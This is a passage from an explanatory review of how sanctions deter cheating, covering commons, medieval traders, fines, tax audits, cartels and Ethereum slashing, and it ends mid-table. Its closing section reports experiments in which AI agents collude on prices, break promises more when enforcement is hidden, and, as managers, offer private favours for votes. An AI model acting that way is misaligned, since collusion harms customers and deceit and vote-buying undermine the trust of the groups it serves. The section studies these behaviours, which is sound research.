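Historical research offers less support for graduated sanctions. Records of European commons over several centuries suggest that members who were free to govern themselves used fewer sanctions than others, and reserved graduated ones mainly for direct threats to the resource. Spanish historians have also revisited the cases, and Peris-Albentosa (2015) argues in *Las huertas valencianas* that the accounts of Valencia by Glick, Ostrom and the political scientist Arthur Maass need updating.

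### Forest groups in Ethiopia

*Conditional Cooperation and Costly Monitoring Explain Success in Forest Commons Management* (Rustagi, Engel and Kosfeld, 2010) covers 49 groups of herders who manage forests together in the Bale mountains of Ethiopia. The team measured members' willingness to cooperate separately from the state of their forest. In an experiment with real money, members stated how much they would contribute for each amount a partner might give. The team classified those who gave more when the partner gave more as *conditional cooperators*, then compared the share of conditional cooperators in each group with the number of young trees per hectare.

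Groups with more conditional cooperators had healthier forests. They also spent more time on patrol, which takes members away from other work, so monitoring probably helped protect the trees. However, the herders were not randomly assigned to groups, and people may become more willing to cooperate after years in a successful group.

Rustagi's *The Interdependence of Formal Rules and Civic Capital* provides a better test of cause by comparing tree species. If rules work by restraining grazing, they should help the young broadleaf trees that cattle eat but not the conifers they avoid. He found this pattern, and the effect was largest for the species most vulnerable to browsing. Differences in soil or rainfall would be unlikely to produce it. The rules needed civic-minded members to be effective. Surveys and experiments indicated that these members enforced the rules, which deterred free riders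 and made others more confident that people would contribute.

### Merchants who refused to hire cheats

Herders can't easily punish one overgrazer by overgrazing themselves. *The rationale and characteristics of sanction systems*, from the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization, points out that this would wreck the whole arrangement to punish one person. Merchants can punish a cheat more easily by refusing to do business with that person alone.

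The economic historian Avner Greif argued in 1989 that the Maghribi traders policed themselves. They were Jewish merchants in the eleventh-century Mediterranean who sent goods to agents overseas, and many of their letters survive from a synagogue storeroom in Cairo. An agent in a distant port could easily lie about prices and keep the difference. According to Greif, the merchants belonged to a coalition whose members all refused to hire an agent who had cheated any one of them.

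Suppose an agent can embezzle 20, and each season's work pays him a premium of 4 over what he could earn elsewhere. His discount factor is 0.9. If only the victim dismisses him and he has a 50% chance of finding another merchant each season, cheating loses him future earnings worth about 3.3. If the whole coalition excludes him for good, he loses 36. To keep him honest, a merchant would have to pay a premium of more than 24 without the coalition, but only a little over 2 with it.

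Greif also explained why a merchant would shun an agent who had cheated somebody else. An agent with a bad name has little future business to lose, so a merchant would have to pay him more to stay honest than an agent with a clean record. The merchants therefore punished cheats out of self-interest, and the second-order free-rider problem didn't arise.

One of Greif's cases is Abun ben Zedaka, an agent in Jerusalem whom merchants accused of embezzlement around 1055. Other Maghribi traders stopped dealing with him until he compensated the trader he was said to have cheated.

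Jeremy Edwards and Sheilagh Ogilvie disputed Greif's account in 2012. They argued that the letters contain few clear cases of collective exclusion, and that the traders also worked with outsiders and used courts to enforce contracts. Greif replied that his critics had misread some of the letters and that the traders seldom went to court. In a book published the same year, the historian Jessica Goldberg also found that legal institutions mattered and that the traders' business ties didn't form a closed coalition. Reputation clearly affected who got work. It is much less certain whether a whole community enforced exclusion. A credible threat of exclusion would leave few cases in the letters, because agents would seldom test it.

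### Deserters among Turkana warriors

The Turkana, nomadic herders in Kenya, raid neighbouring peoples for cattle. In 2011, the anthropologists Sarah Mathew and Robert Boyd reported on 88 of these raids. A typical raiding party had several hundred men, many of them neither relatives nor regular companions, and each man had about a 1% chance of being killed. No central authority could force them to go. A man who turned back or lagged behind in the fighting avoided much of the danger, while his people still gained cattle and security.

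At least one warrior deserted in more than 40% of the raids. If only three men in 300 deserted in each of those raids, fewer than 0.5% of warriors deserted overall. The community punished deserters after about half of those raids. If people agreed that a man had behaved badly, his age-mates might tie him to a tree and beat him, and he might have to give up an animal. Because the punishers acted together and with wider approval, each ran less risk of revenge, as in the models of coordinated punishment.

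Mathew and Boyd didn't compare the penalty with the gain, and a beating is hard to weigh against a 1% risk of death. Their evidence shows that people without a state punish desertion in large groups, but not how many would desert if the punishment stopped. Nicolas Baumard and Pierre Liénard questioned whether the punishers acted for the good of the group. Age-mates who will raid with a deserter again have their own reasons to correct him, since he puts their lives at risk.

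## Field studies of fines, audits and forfeited deposits

The irrigators of Castellón fined thieves much less than the stolen water was worth, and most farmers still obeyed the rules. But a small fine can increase the behaviour it is supposed to prevent, as happened in Israel in 1998 when two economists arranged for several day-care centres to fine parents who collected their children late.

### A fine for late parents

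In *A Fine is a Price*, Gneezy and Rustichini (2000) recorded late pick-ups at ten private day-care centres in Haifa for 20 weeks. The centres closed at four o'clock, and a teacher had to wait with any child whose parents were late. The parents' contract didn't specify any consequence for lateness. After four weeks, six centres chosen at random announced a fine of 10 shekels per child, about $2.70, for delays of ten minutes or more. They added the fines to the monthly bill of 1,400 shekels. At the start of the seventeenth week, they dropped the fine without explanation.

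The table gives the average number of late pick-ups per centre per week, calculated from the study's weekly records.

| Weeks | Six centres that introduced the fine | Four centres that never had it |
|---|---|---|
| 1–4 (before the fine) | 8.0 | 10.0 |
| 5–8 (fine) | 12.3 | 9.1 |
| 9–16 (fine) | 18.5 | 9.3 |
| 17–20 (after the fine) | 18.7 | 8.3 |

Lateness more than doubled at the six centres with a fine and stayed high after they dropped it. Among their 202 children, late pick-ups rose from about 5% of all pick-ups to about 11%, though most parents still came on time.

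The fine failed partly because it didn't clearly meet the deterrence condition. Teachers routinely wrote down who was late, so the chance of detection was close to 1, and the fine only had to exceed what a parent gained by being late. Gneezy and Rustichini didn't measure that gain, but two prices they report help to estimate it. A babysitter earned 15 to 20 shekels an hour, so the 10-shekel fine would have bought 30 to 40 minutes of babysitting. The average salary was 5,595 shekels a month, or about 31 an hour for someone who worked 180 hours. For a parent who stayed at work to earn that wage, a 20-minute delay was worth about 10 shekels and a 30-minute delay about 15. Parents rarely came later than half past four, so the fine was roughly equal to the gain for many of them and too small for some.

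A fine that is too small should leave lateness unchanged or reduce it slightly. For lateness to rise, a 10-shekel fine must have weakened some other penalty by the equivalent of more than 10 shekels. Suppose a parent values being late at 15 shekels but would give up 20 to avoid feeling guilty or worrying about annoying the centre. That parent comes on time. If the fine reduces the guilt or worry to the equivalent of 2 shekels, the total penalty falls to 12 and the parent comes late. When the centre drops the fine, only the 2 remain, so the parent keeps coming late.

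### Why the informal penalty might have fallen

One of Gneezy and Rustichini's two main explanations, the one in their title, is that parents came to see the fine as a price. Before the fine, parents thought the teacher who waited was doing them a favour that they shouldn't abuse. Once lateness had a price, they felt free to buy as much of it as they wanted. This explains why lateness stayed high after the fine ended only if people keep treating something as a commodity after its price is removed.

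Gneezy and Rustichini's other explanation is that parents learned from the fine how lenient the owner was. Their sense of obligation need not have changed. At first, parents didn't know how the owner would react to frequent lateness. For all they knew, she might expel their child. They could infer from the fine that nothing worse would happen. Lateness rose gradually over three or four weeks, as it would if parents were testing how much the centre would tolerate. They had no reason to become more cautious when the fine ended, because they already knew the owner was lenient.

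The two explanations have different implications for designing a penalty. If parents treated the fine as a price, the centre might have done better with no fine at all, but if the fine showed them that the owner was mild, combining it with a threat of expulsion for repeated lateness might have worked. Gneezy and Rustichini conclude that their data can't refute either explanation, and they accept that a large enough fine would reduce lateness. Many American centres charge a substantial fee that rises with the length of the delay, whereas a parent in Haifa who was already ten minutes late paid nothing extra for staying away longer.

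The economist Ariel Rubinstein doubted the data. He complained that nobody had checked the accuracy of the research assistants' records and that he was not allowed to talk to the teachers (Rubinstein 2006, quoted on Econlib, an economics website). In the same piece, *Discussion of "behavioral economics"*, he criticises behavioural economists for publicising striking results without enough scrutiny.

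The original team then repeated the experiment in ten centres over 18 weeks, with some changes Rubinstein had suggested, including getting the managers' permission for Rubinstein to call them. Gneezy and Rustichini (2005), in *The Second Day-Care Center Study*, report that lateness again rose at the six centres with a 10-shekel fine, and rose further after the fine ended. This time they had records for each family, and the increase was larger among families who had often been late before the fine. Those families may have gained most from lateness, in which case a weaker informal penalty would affect them most.

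Other researchers described a similar day-care centre in an online survey. Respondents said that a fine would make them late less often, and they expected to return to their old habits once it ended. This is evidence against a general rule that fines undermine obligations, but people may not predict their own behaviour well, and the respondents could not find out how much lateness a real owner would tolerate.

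### Taxes that someone else reports

Danish tax collectors provide much better evidence on the chance of detection, because they varied it at random. Kleven, Knudsen and colleagues (2011), in *Unwilling or unable to cheat?*, studied a representative sample of more than 40,000 people who filed tax returns. The authorities thoroughly audited a random half and did not audit the other half. The next year they sent letters to randomly chosen people in both groups, some saying that an audit was certain and others that there was a 50% chance of one.

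In Denmark, employers, banks and pension funds report most income directly to the tax authority, which can compare their figures with the taxpayer's. The audits found that people hid less than 1% of this income, but more than a third of the income that only they reported, such as earnings from self-employment. Overall evasion was low because third parties reported most income.

The deterrence condition explains this difference without assuming that employees are more honest. An evader who is caught must pay the unpaid tax plus a fine. If comparing records exposes almost all evasion, a small fine is enough, as with the Japanese patrols that confiscated illegal harvests. But if only a random audit can expose it, and the authority audits one return in twenty, the fine must exceed 19 times the unpaid tax, which is more than any ordinary tax system charges.

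People who work for themselves may differ from employees in other ways, so comparing types of income isn't enough by itself to show that detection causes honesty. The letters threatening audits provide a better test. They led people to declare more self-reported income, and the threat of a certain audit had a larger effect than the threat of a 50% chance of one. They had no effect on income that third parties reported, which people were already declaring. Past audits had a similar effect to the letters, presumably because the people audited expected another audit.

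Kleven and colleagues also examined whether people evade more when they gain more from it. The Danish tax rate jumps at certain incomes, so someone just above a threshold saves more by hiding a krone than someone just below it. Higher tax rates increased evasion of self-reported income only slightly.

In the 1990s, Joel Slemrod, Marsha Blumenthal and Charles Christian studied the effect of letters telling randomly selected taxpayers in Minnesota that the state would closely examine their returns. Compared with people who received no letter, recipients with low and middle incomes increased the income they declared, but those with high incomes reduced it. The researchers suggest that wealthy taxpayers and their advisers treat an audit as a negotiation and start with a low figure. If an audit finds only part of what someone owes, underreporting can be worthwhile even when the audit is certain.

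### Certainty and severity

Research on crime has reached a similar conclusion about detection. *Five Things About Deterrence* (2016), a summary by the US Department of Justice's research agency, the NIJ, calls the certainty of being caught "a vastly more powerful deterrent than the punishment". It draws on work by the criminologist Daniel Nagin. His *Deterrence* explains that earlier studies compared states' crime rates with their punishments, so they couldn't show whether punishment affected crime or crime affected punishment. They also couldn't separate the effect of deterring people from the effect of keeping offenders in prison.

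Nagin considers five studies of imprisonment convincing:

| Threat studied | Effect on offending |
|---|---|
| A short but near-certain jail term for not paying a court fine | Many more people paid |
| At least 25 years in prison for a third serious offence in California | About 20% fewer arrests among people with two such convictions |
| Longer federal sentences for gun crimes in Richmond, Virginia | No apparent effect |
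| Adult instead of juvenile punishment from the age of 18 in Florida | Too small to distinguish from zero |
| Adult instead of juvenile punishment, in a national survey of young men | No convincing effect |

On average, the young men in the survey thought the chance of going to jail for stealing a car was 5.2 percentage points higher once they counted as adults, but this didn't clearly change how much crime they reported committing. Helland and Tabarrok's California study, the source of the 20% figure, also found that the extra years in prison probably cost far more than the reduction in crime was worth.

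In the simplest deterrence condition, doubling the penalty has the same effect as doubling the chance of detection. In practice the effects may differ, for at least two reasons. First, offenders may care much less about distant years. If each year in prison counts for 80% as much as the one before, a sentence of 20 years is only 11% worse than a sentence of ten. Second, as Nagin emphasises, an arrest can harm someone's job, family and reputation before any court passes sentence. If those losses are equivalent to 50 and the sentence to 10, doubling the sentence raises the total penalty from 60 to 70, whereas doubling the chance of arrest doubles the expected penalty.

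Nagin therefore concludes that the chance of being caught deters more than the severity of the punishment. He doesn't claim that penalties are unnecessary, since the people with unpaid fines paid because jail was both unpleasant and nearly certain. The evidence suggests that lengthening an already long sentence adds little deterrence, while the first few days in jail can deter a great deal.

Studies of sudden changes in police numbers support this view. After a terrorist attack on a Jewish centre in Buenos Aires in 1994, the Argentine government posted guards around the clock outside Jewish and Muslim institutions. Rafael Di Tella and Ernesto Schargrodsky found that car thefts fell by about 75% on the protected blocks but did not fall a couple of blocks away. The guards' locations depended on the threat of terrorism, not on where cars were being stolen, and the penalty for theft was the same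 on every block.

### Do cartel fines exceed the profits?

Studies of crime seldom measure what the offender gained. The gain from price-fixing is easier to measure, because economists can estimate the *overcharge*, the amount by which a cartel raised prices above their competitive level.

US sentencing guidelines set the starting point for a price-fixing fine at 20% of the affected sales, on the assumption that price-fixing gains a firm about 10% of the selling price. A fine of twice the gain deters only if the authorities catch more than half of all cartels. If the gain is 16% of sales instead, they have to catch more than 80%.

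Estimates of a cartel's gain vary. John Connor's survey of several hundred cartels put the median overcharge at about 23%. Marcel Boyer and Rachidi Kotchoni corrected for errors and biases in the underlying estimates and got about 16%. A cartel that raises its price also sells less, so its extra profit is not the same as the overcharge.

The chance of detection is harder to estimate, because nobody can count the cartels that were never caught. In 1991, Peter Bryant and Woodrow Eckard used the lifespans of known American cartels to estimate that the authorities caught between 13% and 17% of them each year. Their estimate covers only cartels that were eventually caught, so the figure for all cartels is probably lower.

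Connor and Robert Lande combined such estimates in 2012. They counted fines, damages paid to customers and prison sentences for managers, and concluded that American penalties were only 9% to 21% as large as needed to protect customers. Emmanuel Combe and Constance Monnier examined 64 cartels and judged European fines too low as well. But Marie-Laure Allain, Boyer, Kotchoni and Jean-Pierre Ponssard concluded that most of the European Commission's recent fines were large enough to deter.

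Part of this disagreement is about how to treat time. Suppose a cartel gains 10 a year for five years and has a 15% chance of being caught each year. Dividing the total gain of 50 by 15% gives a required fine of 333, but dividing it by the chance of being caught at some point in the five years, about 56%, gives only 90. Allain and colleagues modelled a cartel whose members decide each year whether to continue, so they compared the fine with the profits at stake in each decision. They also accounted for the fact that the threat of a fine makes members more tempted to break the cartel's agreement.

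Fishing regulators face a similar problem, but their penalties are weaker. Dennis King and Jon Sutinen studied the fishery for cod, haddock and other groundfish off the north-eastern United States. They reported in 2010 that fishers who broke the rules gained nearly five times the expected penalty. Rashid Sumaila, Jackie Alder and Heather Keith had earlier examined vessels caught fishing illegally around the world and estimated that fines would have to be about 24 times larger to match the expected gain.

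King and Sutinen estimated that between 12% and 24% of the catch was illegal, so most of it was legal even though expected penalties were far below the gain from cheating. If American fishers had cared only about income, almost all of them would have broken the rules. Some may have thought the rules were right or worried about their standing in port, and others may have had few good opportunities to cheat. Estimates of an average gain can't separate these reasons, but they do suggest that a penalty below the gain need not lead to widespread cheating, at least while many people have other reasons to obey.

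### Immunity for the first to confess

Cartels keep few records and meet in private, so authorities have tried to raise the chance of detection by giving members a reason to report each other. Under a *leniency programme*, the first member to confess and supply evidence escapes the fine while the others pay, which recreates the prisoner's dilemma within the cartel.

Suppose two firms each face a fine of 100 if the authorities can prove the case, which they have a 20% chance of doing without a confession. If both firms confess, each is equally likely to be first. The table shows a firm's expected fine.

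| | The other firm stays silent | The other firm confesses |
|---|---|---|
| **Stay silent** | 20 | 100 |
| **Confess** | 0 | 50 |

Each firm expects a smaller fine if it confesses, whatever the other firm does. Without the programme, a firm that confessed would pay the full 100, so neither firm would confess.

The table leaves out the cartel's future profits. If the cartel survives only when both firms stay silent and the authorities fail to prove the case, silence is worthwhile for a firm that trusts its partner and expects future profits of more than 25. But if the firm thinks its partner is about to confess, it does better to confess first. The programme works best when members distrust each other. An investigation, a new chief executive or a quarrel over market shares can prompt members to race to confess.

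Massimo Motta and Michele Polo pointed out in 2003 that immunity also reduces the fines cartels expect to pay, which could make forming a cartel more attractive. In the example, two firms that both confess expect to pay 50 each instead of 100. Restricting immunity to the first firm to confess limits the loss in fines and makes it risky to wait for the others to confess.

In 1993, the US Department of Justice made immunity automatic for the first qualifying firm to report a cartel before an investigation had begun. Applications rose from about one a year to about one a month. This doesn't prove that the policy deterred cartels, since more cartels could also produce more confessions. Nathan Miller (2009) found that the number of cartels discovered first rose, then fell below its original level. This is the pattern expected if the policy improved detection, leading existing cartels to confess,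 and also deterred new ones. The later fall could also mean that the remaining cartels had learned to hide better, although this would not explain the initial rise.

A firm can avoid a large fine by reporting its own cartel. The European lorry makers MAN, Volvo/Renault, Daimler, Iveco and DAF colluded on prices for 14 years, until MAN told the European Commission. In 2016 the Commission fined the other four a total of about €2.9 billion. MAN would have been fined about €1.2 billion but paid nothing.

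Leniency also changes how much detection matters relative to the size of the fine. In a laboratory experiment by Maria Bigoni and colleagues, participants could form cartels and report each other. When the first to report got immunity, a large fine deterred cartels even if the experimenters never investigated. Participants feared that a partner would betray them, and a larger fine made betrayal worse. Without immunity, the chance of an investigation mattered more.

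### Deposits that software can destroy

Regulators have to find the offender and collect the fine. Some blockchains avoid both problems by requiring members to hand over a deposit in advance. A *blockchain* is a shared record of transactions that many computers keep in agreement without a central operator. Under *proof of stake*, the computers that propose and approve new entries, called *validators*, must each lock up some of the blockchain's own currency. If a validator breaks certain rules, the software destroys part or all of its deposit, a penalty called *slashing*.

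Ethereum, the largest proof-of-stake blockchain, switched to this system in September 2022. A validator deposits at least 32 ether, Ethereum's currency, and earns a modest return for taking part. It can lose some of its deposit for signing two different blocks of transactions for the same slot, or for casting contradictory votes. Every message carries the validator's digital signature, so two conflicting messages prove the offence. Any validator that spots them can publish the proof, and the validator that adds it to the chain receives a small reward.

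The penalty has three parts. First, the software immediately removes a small share of the deposit. This was 1 ether from a standard deposit of 32 until an upgrade in May 2025 cut it to less than 0.01. Second, the software expels the validator but holds its money for about 36 days, during which it keeps losing small amounts for the votes it can no longer cast. Third, about halfway through that period, the software takes a share of the deposit that depends on how many others committed offences within about 18 days on either side:

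share of deposit lost = 3 × (deposits of all slashed validators / all deposits), up to a maximum of 1.

| Slashed validators' share of all deposits | Third penalty on a deposit of 32 ether |
|---|---|
| 0.01% | 0.01 |
| 1% | 0.96 |
| 10% | 9.6 |
| 20% | 19.2 |
| One-third or more | 32 |

The multiplier is three because the most serious attack, making two conflicting blocks final, requires validators with at least a third of all deposits. Ethereum treats a block as final when validators with two-thirds of all deposits have voted for it. Any two groups of that size must overlap by at least a third of all deposits, and the validators in the overlap have voted for both blocks. Attackers whose offence is large enough to succeed therefore lose their whole deposits, while a validator who makes an isolated mistake loses very little.

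Unlike most regulators, Ethereum penalises an offender more heavily when others commit the same offence, because contradictory votes are dangerous only when many validators cast them. If more than a third of validators used the same program and an error in it made them cast contradictory votes, they would all lose their entire deposits, even if they were honest. Validators therefore have a reason to avoid the most popular software. Cosmos, another proof-of-stake network, takes a fixed 5% for signing conflicting blocks, however many validators do it.

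The software doesn't treat every failure to cooperate as an attack. A validator that goes offline misses its rewards and pays a penalty of similar size, since other validators can't tell whether it is idle, disconnected or deliberately withholding votes. Larger losses begin only if so many validators are missing that new blocks stop becoming final. The missing validators then gradually lose their deposits until the active ones hold two-thirds of all deposits again.

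Ethereum slashed roughly 500 validators between December 2020, when the first validators started work, and late 2025, when it had more than a million. Most of these cases seem to have been accidents. Operators often keep a backup computer, and if it starts while the main one is still running, the two can sign conflicting messages. In February 2021, the company Staked lost about 18 ether when 75 of its validators were slashed after a configuration error. Ethereum slashed about 40 more in September 2025, again because of operators' mistakes.

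These figures are consistent with the penalty deterring attacks, but we would expect the same figures if few validators could gain by attacking. The recorded penalties can't distinguish between these explanations because the software has never imposed the largest penalty.

### When the gain lies outside the system

A validator can lose no more than the deposit it has locked up, even if it gains far more by cheating. In April 2023, an Ethereum validator exploited a flaw in software meant to keep pending transactions private. It signed a second, conflicting block that let it take tokens from automated traders. Ethereum detected the offence and slashed the validator, which lost about 1 ether, then worth around $1,800. US prosecutors later put the value of the stolen tokens at about $25 million, nearly 14,000 times the penalty. Even the whole deposit was worth only about $58,000.

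Detection was certain and quick, but the penalty was far too small because Ethereum bases it on the validator's deposit and the number of simultaneous offenders, not on the amount the validator took. Prosecutors charged two brothers with fraud in 2024, and their trial ended in November 2025 without a verdict. A court can impose a penalty larger than the deposit, but only if it can identify the person behind the validator and establish that the act was a crime.

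Validators who attacked the whole network would lose much more. With about 36 million ether on deposit, they would have to forfeit at least 12 million to make two conflicting blocks final, or at least $36 billion at an illustrative price of $3,000 per ether. That should deter anyone whose possible gain is smaller. But someone who had bet heavily on a fall in the price of ether could profit from the damage, and a hostile government might accept the loss to disable the network. Neither gain appears in Ethereum's records, so the software can't adjust the penalty to match it.

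The same deposit can also secure several services. Since April 2025, the EigenLayer system has been able to slash ether that owners have pledged both to Ethereum and to other services. Suppose a deposit of 100 backs three services, and a validator could gain 40 by cheating any one of them. The deposit is large enough to deter each offence separately, but cheating all three at once would gain 120, which is more than the validator could lose.

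## Experiments with AI agents

Researchers have tested penalties on AI agents, programs that choose whether to cooperate. Some agents start with no information about the game and learn by *reinforcement learning*, which makes an action more likely after a high score and less likely after a low one. A penalty lowers the score, and the agent usually has to incur it many times before its behaviour changes. Other agents are *language models*, programs trained on huge amounts of text. A language model reads a description of the rules and replies with a decision, so it can respond to a penalty before anyone has imposed it. But its training finished before the experiment, so the penalties it receives affect it only as part of the text it reads.

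### Agents that learn from rewards

In *Silly rules improve the capacity of agents to learn stable enforcement* (2020), Raphael Köster and colleagues trained agents to gather berries in a simulated landscape. Some berries were poisonous, but the harm came later, so the agents had trouble learning what had caused it. They did better when eating these berries was taboo, because other agents punished those that ate them. Adding a second taboo, on a harmless berry, helped agents learn to punish and to comply faster and more reliably. One explanation is that more rules give agents more chances to see what their group punishes. The game rewarded agents for punishing offenders, so the experiment shows how agents can learn to enforce a rule, but not whether they would enforce it if doing so left them worse off.

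Economists have used similar agents to study price-fixing. In 2020, Emilio Calvano and colleagues had programs set prices in a simulated market using *Q-learning*. Each program kept a table of the estimated profit from each price in each situation, and updated an entry after trying that price. The programs couldn't communicate and weren't instructed to collude, but they learned to charge well above the competitive price. When the researchers made one program cut its price, its rival did the same, and both later returned to high prices. This resembled the price wars that deter cheating in Green and Porter's cartel.

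Later studies cast doubt on that interpretation. According to *Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence* (2026), Epivent and Lambin found that price wars followed price rises as well as cuts. A firm that raises its price hasn't cheated the cartel, so a response to both isn't aimed at cheating. When Calvano's team also paired trained programs with new partners, the programs' share of the extra profit that a perfect cartel would bring fell from 85% to about 20%, then partly recovered as they learned again. When Eschenbaum and colleagues changed the pairings but allowed no further learning, prices fell to the competitive level on average. If the programs had learned a general policy of punishing price cuts, it should have worked against new partners too.

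*Learning to Charge More* (2025) proves that Q-learning firms can settle on high prices without the threat of retaliation. A program that rarely tries other prices may not discover that a lower one would earn more. The paper cites a 2022 study in which programs that learned only from the prices they tried stayed close to monopoly prices, while programs that also estimated what other prices would have earned priced competitively. An authority might therefore end this kind of collusion by changing how the programs learn.

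A penalty imposed from outside can also reduce collusion. *Artificial Intelligence and Algorithmic Price Collusion in Two-sided Markets* (Chica and colleagues, 2024) examines platforms that serve two groups, such as buyers and sellers, who each benefit from the other's presence. *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems* (Idowu, Almasoud and Alfahid, 2026) summarises the results. Without intervention, the platforms' Q-learning programs reliably learned to collude. Chica and colleagues then subtracted a penalty from a program's score whenever its price exceeded the market average. As they increased the penalty, collusion fell sharply and approached zero.

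If the average covers only current prices, two platforms that charge the same high price both escape the penalty. But if their prices differ, the one that charges more is penalised, so each has a reason to charge slightly less than the other, much as members under the hired gun mechanism have a reason to withhold slightly less. The simulated authority could also write the penalty directly into its subjects' learning rule. A real regulator would have to charge a fine and rely on firms to train their software on profits after fines.

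### Language models that can pay to punish

*Corrupted by Reasoning* (Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues, 2025) adapted Gürerk's experiment, in which people chose between groups with and without sanctions. Seven copies of the same language model played 15 rounds. The payoffs and the options to punish or reward matched the original, and each token spent on punishment took three from its target. With all seven in one group, an agent that withheld 20 tokens gained about 15.4. It would lose 18 if each of the other six spent one token to punish it.

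The team compared ordinary language models with *reasoning models*, which are trained to work through a problem at length before answering. In the table, an agent counts as a free rider in any round where it contributed 5 tokens or fewer.

| Player | Average contribution | Choosing sanctions | Punishments per reward | Free riders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People (Gürerk's experiment) | 18.3 | 93% by the end | 1.66 | Almost none by the end |
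| Llama-3.3-70B | 18.7 | 99.6% | 0.06 | 0% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 14.9 | 59% | 0.50 | 0% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 14.3 | 98% | 0.05 | 0% |
| GPT-4o | 13.7 | 98% | 0.00 | 0% |
| o3-mini, high effort (reasoning) | 12.6 | 70% | 0.88 | 30% |
| o3-mini, medium effort (reasoning) | 11.1 | 100% | 0.71 | 0% |
| o3-mini, low effort (reasoning) | 9.3 | 43% | 0.22 | 7% |
| o1-preview (reasoning) | 9.2 | 48% | 0.08 | 51% |
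| o1-mini (reasoning) | 5.4 | 28% | 0.60 | 69% |

Llama contributed as much as people did but used about 17 rewards for each punishment, whereas people punished more often than they rewarded. GPT-4o agents almost always joined the group with sanctions and hardly ever punished, yet they earned the most, 48 of a possible 52 tokens a round. The penalties members imposed can't explain this cooperation, although the possibility of punishment might have helped.

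More punishment didn't reliably raise earnings. The high-effort version of o3-mini earned 37 tokens a round, less than the 40 each agent would have earned if none had contributed or punished. Its contributions should have raised average earnings to about 47.5, so punishment must have destroyed roughly 10.6 tokens per agent per round. The results for this version and for o1-preview each come from a single run.

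In some of its explanations, o1-mini wrote that contributing nothing would maximise its own payoff, but such explanations don't necessarily reveal what produced the choice. The prompts also gave the agents no explicit goal, so the models may have interpreted the aim of the game differently. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues ran the experiment in early 2025, and all the models they tested are now old.

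### Penalties that lower contributions

*LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (Teo, working draft, June 2026) directly compares people and agents. Teo used the four-member public goods game, with ten rounds, and six sizes of Qwen 2.5, a family of language models whose size is measured in billions of adjustable values. Each token spent on punishment took three from the target.

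| Player | Last-round contribution without punishment | With punishment | Change | Who received more punishment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 3.0 | 15.2 | +12.2 | |
| 0.5 billion | 9.78 | 9.53 | −0.25 | Little difference |
| 1.5 billion | 12.99 | 10.79 | −2.20 | High contributors |
| 3 billion | 11.45 | 9.12 | −2.32 | Little difference |
| 7 billion | 15.56 | 13.59 | −1.97 | High contributors |
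| 14 billion | 12.47 | 10.29 | −2.18 | High contributors |
| 32 billion | 8.01 | 7.50 | −0.51 | Low contributors |

Three of the models punished high contributors more than low ones. When punishment is targeted this way, a larger penalty makes cheating more attractive. People who punish cooperators are often retaliating, but Teo found almost no link between the punishment an agent received in one round and the punishment it imposed in the next. Changing the word "punishment" to "fee", "deduction" or "points" had no consistent effect.

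Bad targeting can't fully explain the fall in contributions. They fell most in the 3-billion model, which punished high and low contributors about equally, but they also fell slightly in the largest model, which mainly punished low contributors. Another possible explanation is that these agents hardly adjust to what happens during the game. Without punishment, people's contributions decline by about 0.9 tokens a round, while the models' contributions rose slightly on average at every size, so punishment had no decline to prevent. Teo's program also recorded zero punishment whenever it couldn't interpret an agent's reply, so the agents may have punished more than the data show.

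The problem occurs in more than one family of models. *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions* (August 2026) found that costly punishment lowered contributions in four of the nine models it could compare. Contributions fell furthest in the models that punished most. That correlation doesn't show which caused the other, since agents may also punish more when contributions collapse. In the two models whose contributions didn't change, no agent bought any punishment.

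Some agents respond to punishment as people do. In one game described in *Bias Cascade* (2026), a model used punishment at the start and nobody punished again, yet contributions stayed higher than in a game without punishment. The paper presents this game as an example of success, so this result doesn't show how often models succeed.

### A manager with the power to punish

If agents punish badly when all of them can do it, a group could let just one agent punish. *The Politician, the Liar, and the Obedient Worker* (Seyedin, Yun and colleagues, 2026) tested this in groups of one manager and four workers. An agent gained 13.6 tokens by withholding all 20 of its own. The manager saw every contribution and could spend up to 10 tokens a round on punishment, each of which took three from a worker. Spending five tokens on a single worker who gave nothing took away 15, which was enough to deter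 it. But if all four workers gave nothing and the manager divided the full budget equally, each would lose only 7.5. As in the prisoner's dilemma, a penalty could be large enough to protect existing cooperation but too small to start it.

Seyedin and colleagues counted an agent as cooperating if it contributed anything. By this measure, cooperation rose from 16% without a manager to 100% with one in groups of Grok 3, and from 0% to between 56% and 76% in groups of Qwen Plus. But in this comparison, only the groups with a manager could exchange messages. In a separate experiment without managers, messages alone raised Grok's cooperation from 4.5% to 95% and Qwen's to 62%. Communication could therefore account for most of the manager's apparent effect.

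Mixed-model groups provide a fairer comparison because all of them could communicate. With an elected manager, every mix reached 99–100% cooperation. Without one, cooperation fell by 9 to 19.5 percentage points in the mixes that included Qwen and by only 0.5 in the mix that didn't. When an unmanaged group included both Qwen and Grok, their contributions drifted towards zero by the last round. The manager could also hand out rewards, so punishment may not explain the whole effect.

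Agents seemed to be more honest when enforcement was visible. Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-4o and Grok broke no promises about their contributions when the whole group could see whom the manager punished and why. When punished agents got no explanation and nobody else saw the penalty, the three models broke between 2% and 4.3% of their promises. Qwen broke about 21% in both cases. These differences are small for an experiment with five trials per setup, and results could vary widely between sets of trials. Gemini's cooperation rate was 96% in one set without a manager or messages and 55.5% in another.

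AI enforcers can also pursue their own interests, as Andreoni and Gee warned that human enforcers can. When the manager's job came with a salary of 5 tokens a round, five of the six models offered private favors in exchange for votes. Groups whose members were all the same model never voted a manager out.

### Fining agents that divide a market

In *Institutional AI*, Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues (2026) tested escalating penalties on language models that ran competing firms. They used a *Cournot market*, in which firms choose how much to produce and the price falls as total output rises. Two firms each made products A and B. One could make A for $40 a unit and B for $50, and the other had the opposite costs. Lin and colleagues had earlier found that language models tend to divide this market, with each firm concentrating on the product it makes more cheaply.

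For each product, the price in dollars is 100 minus half the total output. If the firms compete, each earns about $1,444 a round. If each makes only the product it can make more cheaply and limits output to keep the price high, each earns $1,800, or about $356 more. Dividing the market this way requires cooperation, since either firm could earn another $200 in a round by entering the other's market. The penalties were meant to break up this cooperation for the customers' benefit.

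A monitoring program that wasn't a language model looked for signs of collusion in the firms' output. It checked whether one firm dominated each product, whether each firm specialised, and whether the firms' output moved together or barely differed. A second program imposed the penalties. The table compares these penalties with the gain from dividing the market perfectly, and its last column applies the deterrence condition to one round of collusion.

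| Penalty | Loss to a firm earning $1,800 | Loss relative to the gain | Detection rate needed |
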